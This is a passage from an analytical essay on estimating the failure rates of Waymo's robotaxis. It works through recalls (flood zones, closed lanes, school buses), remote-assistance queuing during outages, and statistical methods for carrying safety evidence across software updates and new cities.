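The single event is also weak evidence of how often the fault would cause trouble. Waymo's fleet had driven roughly 230 million rider-only miles by 20 April. If this was the only such event, the estimated rate is one in 230 million miles, with an interval from about one in 40 million to one in 9 billion. That average would be nearly useless for predicting the next failure, because the risk is close to zero on a dry day in Phoenix and much higher during a storm in Texas.

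The limits Waymo placed on all these cars on the day of the flood did not end the problem. In May the company paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News. Either the limits missed some dangerous places, or the cars also had trouble with water on slower roads. In its letter acknowledging the recall, NHTSA told Waymo to file an amended report describing the final remedy.

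Waymo's other recall on 19 November also followed a single reported event. A Waymo had obeyed an officer directing traffic, but then something briefly blocked its view of the officer and the car was involved in a collision. According to Rivers, a car might stop for hand signals but fail to stay stopped. Waymo had finished updating the cars on 6 November, almost two weeks before it filed the notice.

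### When many cars stop at once

A fleet can also fail when its cars stop. During the San Francisco power outage of December 2025, Waymo cars shut down on the city's streets. CBS News lists this among the fleet's problems in the city, along with traffic disruptions during the Fourth of July fireworks.

A power cut can stop many driverless cars for two different reasons, which would look much the same to someone stuck behind them. The driving software might be unable to handle a traffic light that has gone dark, in which case each car would stop even if it were the only one on the road. Or the software might be able to cross such junctions but request confirmation from a remote agent for some decisions. A few agents could easily help a few cars, but after a power cut hundreds of cars might send requests within minutes and have to wait.

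Suppose that 300 cars ask for help at the same moment, 30 agents are on duty, and each request takes two minutes. The agents answer the requests in ten rounds, so the last cars wait 18 minutes for a reply and the average wait is nine minutes. If only 30 cars had asked, none would have waited. If the fleet doubled and the number of agents stayed the same, 600 cars would ask and the average wait would be 19 minutes:

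| Cars asking at once | Average wait | Total waiting time |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | None | None |
| 300 | 9 minutes | 45 hours |
| 600 | 19 minutes | 190 hours |

Doubling the number of cars more than quadruples the waiting. Multiplying a small fleet's stoppages per mile by a large fleet's mileage would therefore underestimate the problem. For a pure software fault, this calculation would give about the right average, although the stoppages would still come in clusters.

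The company could use its own records to tell the two causes apart. If cars stood still without requesting help, or while agents were free, the fault would be in the software. If cars waited longer as more requests came in, the cause would be overloaded shared support. New software could fix the first problem. The company could reduce the second by adding agents or by making the software request help less often.

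For estimating how often this happens, 300 cars that stop in one power cut count as a single event.

The June recall shows that the two kinds of failure can be linked. Part of Waymo's remedy was to let remote staff do more for a car that had entered a construction zone. Supporting seven cars in a day this way should be easy, but a storm or earthquake that closed roads across a region could produce many more requests at once, and staff would have less time for each car.

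### Why the crash rate hardly changed

Waymo reports 95% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had, which is consistent with everything the regulators described. The 13 spring entries caused no collisions or injuries, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones*, and Waymo reported none from the 11 in autumn, so none of the 24 would count as a crash. The published crash data also end in June 2026, before the autumn entries.

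The human benchmarks leave out freeways, so they cannot show whether Waymo's cars are safer than people on freeways. If Waymo's total includes freeway miles, the comparison matches those miles with human crash rates from other roads.

The DMV was concerned about what could happen if a car entered a closed lane while people were working there. Twenty-four entries without a collision are only modest reassurance. If the entries were independent, the zero-event rule would put the 95% upper limit on the chance of a collision at about 12% per entry. But cars that enter the same closure may face the same conditions, for example because the workers are all at the far end. If there was a single closure on each of the four days when several cars entered, and the other six entries were separate, there were only ten independent trials, and the limit rises to 26%.

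Waymo's fleet has driven so many miles that a fourth serious-injury crash, even one in a construction zone, would only reduce its advantage from 95% to 93%. The reduction would be the same whether the car injured one worker or five.

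## How updates and new driving conditions change the rate

A cumulative crash rate can also rise slowly when the software gets worse. Suppose a new Waymo release doubled the rate of any-injury crashes, from 0.67 to 1.34 per million miles, and drove 16 million miles in its first four weeks. It would have about 21 injury crashes instead of 11, but the cumulative rate would rise only from 0.67 to 0.71 because it also includes the 271.3 million miles driven before the release.

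That cumulative rate averages over many releases, five cities, and different seasons, hours and types of road. A company or regulator usually has to decide something narrower, such as whether the next release should drive in Denver this winter. The average is a good guide to that decision only if the software and driving conditions stay much the same.

### The mix of driving conditions

An operating condition is a kind of driving with its own risk, such as freeway driving at night. A fleet's overall failure rate depends on how its miles divide among these conditions:

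overall rate = sum over all operating conditions of (share of miles in the condition × failure rate in the condition)

A fleet's overall failure rate can change when it drives in different places, even if the software performs as well as before in each place. Suppose the software has 0.5 failures per million miles on quiet streets and 3 on busy ones. If the fleet does 90% of its driving on quiet streets, the overall rate is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.75 failures per million miles. If it divides its miles equally between the two, the rate is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 1.75. Waymo's human benchmarks weight human crash rates by location in the same way.

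A change in the mix of driving conditions can hide an improvement. Suppose a new release cuts both rates by 20%, to 0.4 and 2.4, while the share of miles on busy streets rises from 10% to 30%. The overall rate becomes 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 2.4 = 1.00, a third higher than before the update. An analyst who saw only the overall rate would wrongly conclude that the new release made the system worse.

Companies sometimes deliberately change the mix of roads their cars drive on, as Waymo did when it kept its cars away from roads that were likely to flood. Waymo also changed the mix when it stopped driving on freeways. If its cars, like human drivers, crash less often per mile on freeways than on city streets, leaving the freeways will raise their overall crash rate, even if no road has become more dangerous for them.

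### One car's mix and the whole fleet's rates

Two cars with the same software can have different overall failure rates if one spends more time in difficult conditions. In *Dynamic safety assessment of Autonomous Vehicle based on Multivariate Bayesian Inference (DyAVSA)*, Popov (2025) proposes estimating the rate for each car. The method counts the car's miles in each condition to find its mix of conditions, takes the failure rate for each condition from pooled fleet data, and combines the two using the formula above. The failure rates come from the fleet because a single car may never drive enough to measure its own accident rate on wet freeways at night, although it soon drives enough to show how often it uses them.

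Both parts of the estimate start from a prior. For the mix, Popov uses a Dirichlet distribution, which treats prior beliefs as if they were miles already driven. His example has five conditions and a prior worth 100 miles, ten of them in the most dangerous condition. One car, which he numbers 3, then drives another 100 miles, 45 of them in that condition. Its estimated share there becomes

(10 + 45) / (100 + 100) = 27.5%

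A beta distribution represents the failure rate within each driving condition. The prior for the most dangerous condition is equivalent to observing two accidents in 301 miles. If the fleet's five cars together drive 127 miles in that condition without an accident, the estimated rate falls from 2/301 to 2/428 accidents per mile.

Popov's inputs imply these average rates for two of the cars, in accidents per 1,000 miles:

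| Car | Share of miles in the worst condition | Own record, no accidents | Fleet record, no accidents | Fleet record, after two accidents by car 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car 1 | 8.5% | 2.15 | 1.89 | 2.19 |
| Car 3 | 27.5% | 3.00 | 2.57 | 3.43 |

Without any accidents, the fleet average would be 2.45, which is too high for car 1 and too low for car 3. Car 3's two accidents also raise the estimate for car 1, which had none. This is reasonable because the same software would drive car 1 in the same conditions.

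Popov calls these examples contrived. He looked for suitable field data in American, British and German accident databases, but they lacked enough detail. An analyst needs to know both the number of accidents and the miles driven in each condition, and public records seldom give the miles. The invented cars also have an accident every few hundred miles, so the example shows how the method works but not how much a real fleet would gain from it.

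The method assumes that a car can reliably recognise which condition it is in. The basic version also assumes that data from one condition is irrelevant to estimating the rates in others. Popov himself doubts this second assumption, because one software fault could cause accidents in several conditions. If the rates tend to be high together, a very high overall rate is more likely than under the basic version. The software also has to stay the same while the fleet collects data.

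He suggests that a manufacturer could warn or stop only the cars whose mix of driving conditions makes them too dangerous, instead of recalling all of them. This would suit privately owned cars better than robotaxis. A taxi company may send the same car downtown on Monday and to the airport on Tuesday, so estimating the risk for each district and time of day would make more sense.

A company could also use the method to forecast its failure rate in a new city. It would estimate the mix of driving conditions there, perhaps from data on human drivers, and apply the rates it had already measured in each condition. The forecast fails if the city has a condition the fleet has hardly ever driven in, such as snow in Denver for Waymo.

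### Carrying evidence across a change

Koopman warns that every software update could invalidate earlier experience, and that updates may come weekly. Changes in the driving environment can also invalidate it. An analyst therefore has to decide how much of the old record still applies.

| Method | Use of the old record | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Discard it | None | None about the old record, but the new one must be long enough |
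| Pool it | Old and new miles count equally | The change did not affect the failure rate |
| Reliability growth model | The past trend predicts the next rate | The latest change continues the trend |
| Conservative Bayesian bound | Old miles count in part | Engineers can justify a probability that the new conditions are no worse |
| Insurance credibility weighting | Experience elsewhere fills gaps in the local record | Known places show how much a new place is likely to differ |

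Discarding the record is the most cautious choice, but a release may not last long enough to build a new one. In autumn 2025, Waymo's fleet drove about 2 million miles a week, so a release that every car ran for nine weeks would cover 18 million miles. Even if it had no fatal crashes, the upper bound from the zero-event rule would be about 15 times the human fatality rate. Pooling avoids this problem, but as the doubled crash rate showed, a bad release can go unnoticed among hundreds of millions of older miles.

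Software engineers developed reliability growth models for programs that improve as developers find and fix faults. One of the simplest, the Duane model, assumes that failures accumulate as a power of the distance driven:

expected failures after *n* miles = *an*^*b*

If *b* is less than 1, the software is improving, and its current failure rate is *b* times its cumulative rate. For example, if a test fleet has 70 failures in its first million miles and *b* is 0.7, the estimated current rate is 49 failures per million miles.

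In a 2019 study, Zhao and colleagues applied eight such models to 51 months of Waymo's road tests in California, which included 528 disengagements, or handovers to the human on board. The state's records gave only monthly totals, so the researchers placed the events at random within each month. The models' forecasts differed, and most models were consistently too optimistic or too pessimistic. The researchers corrected much of this bias by comparing each model's earlier forecasts with what happened next. After this correction, most models predicted a median distance of about 7,000 to 8,000 miles to the next disengagement.

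Such forecasts can help a company plan its tests, but they cannot show that the latest update is safe. An update could multiply the failure rate, and the forecast would not change until the next failure. If crashes happen once in millions of miles, the next one might come long after the whole fleet had the update. Disengagements are also a poor measure of safety, since they depend partly on how readily the human takes over.

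Conservative Bayesian inference, which uses the worst prior consistent with what engineers believe, can give the old record some weight. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a car that drives in the same city in winter and then in summer. For each season, the engineers are 80% confident that the car fails in at most 1 in 10,000 scenarios. They are also 90% confident that the car is no more likely to fail in summer than in winter, because difficult scenarios make up 9% of summer driving and 14% of winter driving. They want to know how confident they can be that the summer failure probability is at most 1 in 1,000.

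After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, the published answer is 84.4% if the engineers have no winter record. If the car has also completed 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure, the answer rises to about 89.9%. By this calculation, the 1,000 winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones. Further winter driving raises the answer less and less, because it cannot remove the engineers' 10% doubt about whether summer is worse.

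These figures look too high for a worst case. The stated beliefs allow a prior with an 80% probability that the summer failure probability is 1 in 10,000 and a 20% probability that it is just over 1 in 1,000. With no winter record, 200 clean scenarios would raise the 80% probability to 82.7%, not the paper's 84.4%. Another prior that fits the same beliefs gives 84.7% with the winter record, not the paper's 89.9%. The paper omits its proof, so it is hard to tell why the results differ. The general approach still makes sense, but the exchange rate of 1,000 scenarios for 120 may not be right even for this example.

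Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues keep the software fixed and leave updates to future work. To extend the method to a new release, engineers would have to judge how likely it is to be no worse than the last one. They can use weather and traffic records to assess a change of season, but assessing a change of software would require evidence from testing, and the tests could miss a situation that the update made more dangerous.

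### Pricing a city with no record

Insurers have to set a price for a new city before they have any claims there. They usually start with credibility theory, a method for deciding how much weight a small record deserves:

estimated rate = *Z* × local rate + (1 − *Z*) × average rate

*Z* is between 0 and 1, and it is higher when there is more local experience and when places really differ from one another. Jang estimated *Z* for Waymo from 648 reported crashes in four cities between June 2025 and April 2026. These crashes include minor ones, so the crash rates are much higher than Waymo's injury crash rate.

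| City | Crashes per million miles | *Z* | Estimate after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 2.90 | 0.46 | 4.37 |
| San Francisco | 6.98 | 0.39 | 6.14 |
| Los Angeles | 7.23 | 0.32 | 6.11 |
| Austin | 10.15 | 0.12 | 6.12 |

Austin has the highest local rate, but that rate is based on only about 7 million miles, so Austin's estimate moves most of the way back to the average of 5.59. Even for Phoenix, with about 47 million miles, the local record has less than half the weight in the estimate.

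Jang then extends the method to cities where the insurer has no record. A machine-learning model scores how similar two cities are, using their roads, population, commuting habits and crashes by human drivers. On a scale up to 1, Boston's similarity to San Francisco is 0.87, and Denver's similarity to Austin is 0.76. The more a new city resembles one with a long record, the more weight that record gets.

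The resulting predictions are very uncertain. The middle estimate for Denver is 0.98 crashes per million miles, with a 95% interval from 0.20 to 3.94. For Miami it is 0.68, with an interval from 0.05 to 11.3, so the upper limit is about 250 times the lower one. The middle estimates also look too low, since no city in the data had a rate below 2.90. The formula for new cities seems to leave out the effect of the software version. Jang estimates that the version in about 99% of the crash records multiplies the rate by about six. Including that effect would bring Denver's figure close to the average for the four existing cities.

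Jang tested the method by hiding each city in turn and predicting its crashes from the other three. Allowing for differences between cities worked far better than giving them all one rate. The similarity scores did not clearly help, and simulations suggested that detecting a benefit would take about 12 cities. Waymo now operates in 15, so a better test may soon be possible if the company publishes mileage for each.

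The method's bigger assumption is that the same things make a city dangerous for human drivers and for the software. Jang concedes that the scores may miss risks particular to driverless cars, such as construction zones and emergency vehicles. The public version labels are also too broad to distinguish individual updates, so the method cannot yet predict much about the next release.

### The school-bus recall

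US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. In autumn 2025, Waymo cars repeatedly stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove past them.

The cause was an interaction between an old feature and a new one, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo had designed its software to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that change, the software could wrongly classify a car waiting for a school bus as an obstruction and move it out of the way. The older feature had not caused this behaviour before the release, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September.

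The first event that Waymo later traced to the fault happened on 22 September. Media reports prompted NHTSA to open an investigation on 17 October, according to its notice *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo's engineers found the fault that month while studying a rise in such events. On 30 October the company decided to send out a fix before the next regular release, and all 3,067 affected cars had it by 17 November. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault and reported no collisions.

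The violations continued at first. The Austin school district had documented 19 since the start of the school year, and it told regulators that five came after Waymo's reassuring letter of 5 November, the trade magazine School Bus Fleet reported. The rollout continued until 17 November, so some of the five may have involved cars that did not yet have the fix. By 1 December Waymo had received a 20th citation in Austin, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Waymo issuing recall over safety concerns involving school buses*. Waymo nevertheless said the update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

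A later violation had a different cause, described by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote agent in Michigan a query about whether the bus had active signals. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Removing the fault from the August release could not have prevented this violation.

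Atlanta's schools reported six violations between May and November 2025, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). If the earliest was in May, it came three months before the August release that Waymo blamed. The violations probably had several causes, and the fix may have addressed only one. If the August fault caused 70% of violations, for example, fixing it completely would still leave 30%.

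In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query to investigate whether Waymo's recall remedy was adequate. The query covers 2,895 cars, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. NHTSA said most of the school bus safety violations happened after Waymo finished installing the remedy.

That is a good reason to investigate, but it does not by itself show that the update failed, because the period after the fix was much longer and the fleet was growing. Suppose there were 20 violations in the 10 school weeks before a fix and 25 in the 35 school weeks after it, while encounters with stopped buses doubled from 1,000 to 2,000 a week. The fix would have reduced the rate by 82%, from 20 in 10,000 encounters to 25 in 70,000, even though most of the violations came after it.

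Exposure here should be counted in encounters with stopped school buses rather than miles, because a car driving on a Sunday is unlikely to meet one. Waymo said in January that its cars safely handled "thousands of school bus encounters weekly", according to Education Week (2026). Without an exact number, outsiders cannot calculate the violation rate or check the claim that Waymo's cars do better than people.

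Waymo's best evidence is that it has received no citations for this since March 2026. In autumn 2025, Austin alone averaged about 1.5 violations a week. If the period since March included about 20 school weeks, the upper limit for the whole fleet under the zero-event rule would be 0.15 citations a week. That would be a large improvement if schools and police were still checking for violations as carefully as before. But not every violation leads to a citation, and the event on 22 September did not. The improvement also seems to have come months after the original update, so later software or better remote assistance may have contributed.

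### When updates are worth the risk

One software update can change how every car in a fleet drives, which is an advantage over human drivers. Even a partial fix can prevent many failures if every car has it. Waymo installed its school-bus fix across its fleet in 12 days. Five human drivers also passed the bus in the January incident, and a software update can't change how they drive.

The same process put the fault in every car in the first place. Whether an update is worth the risk depends on how serious a new fault could be and how quickly the company would find it. Suppose an update removes a fault that causes 20 failures a year, but has a 10% chance of introducing one that causes 100 a year. If the company would find and remove the new fault within two months, its expected cost is

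0.10 × 100 × 2/12 = 1.7 failures

The update is worthwhile if the failures are equally serious, but it may not be if the old fault delays passengers and the new one could kill a child. The company may also need more than one attempt to remove a fault, as the repeated entries into closed freeway lanes showed.

Companies can limit the damage from a faulty release by trying it in a few cars first, but this works better for common faults than for rare ones. During the nine weeks from mid-September to 17 November, Waymo's fleet drove roughly 18 million miles and received the 12 citations that Waymo linked to the school-bus fault, or one per 1.5 million miles. A trial with 5% of the cars would have covered about 100,000 miles a week. At that rate, the first citation would have taken 15 weeks on average, longer than the fault lasted in the whole fleet. Testing the new release on recordings of earlier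 school-bus encounters could have revealed the fault much faster, because every test would have involved a bus.
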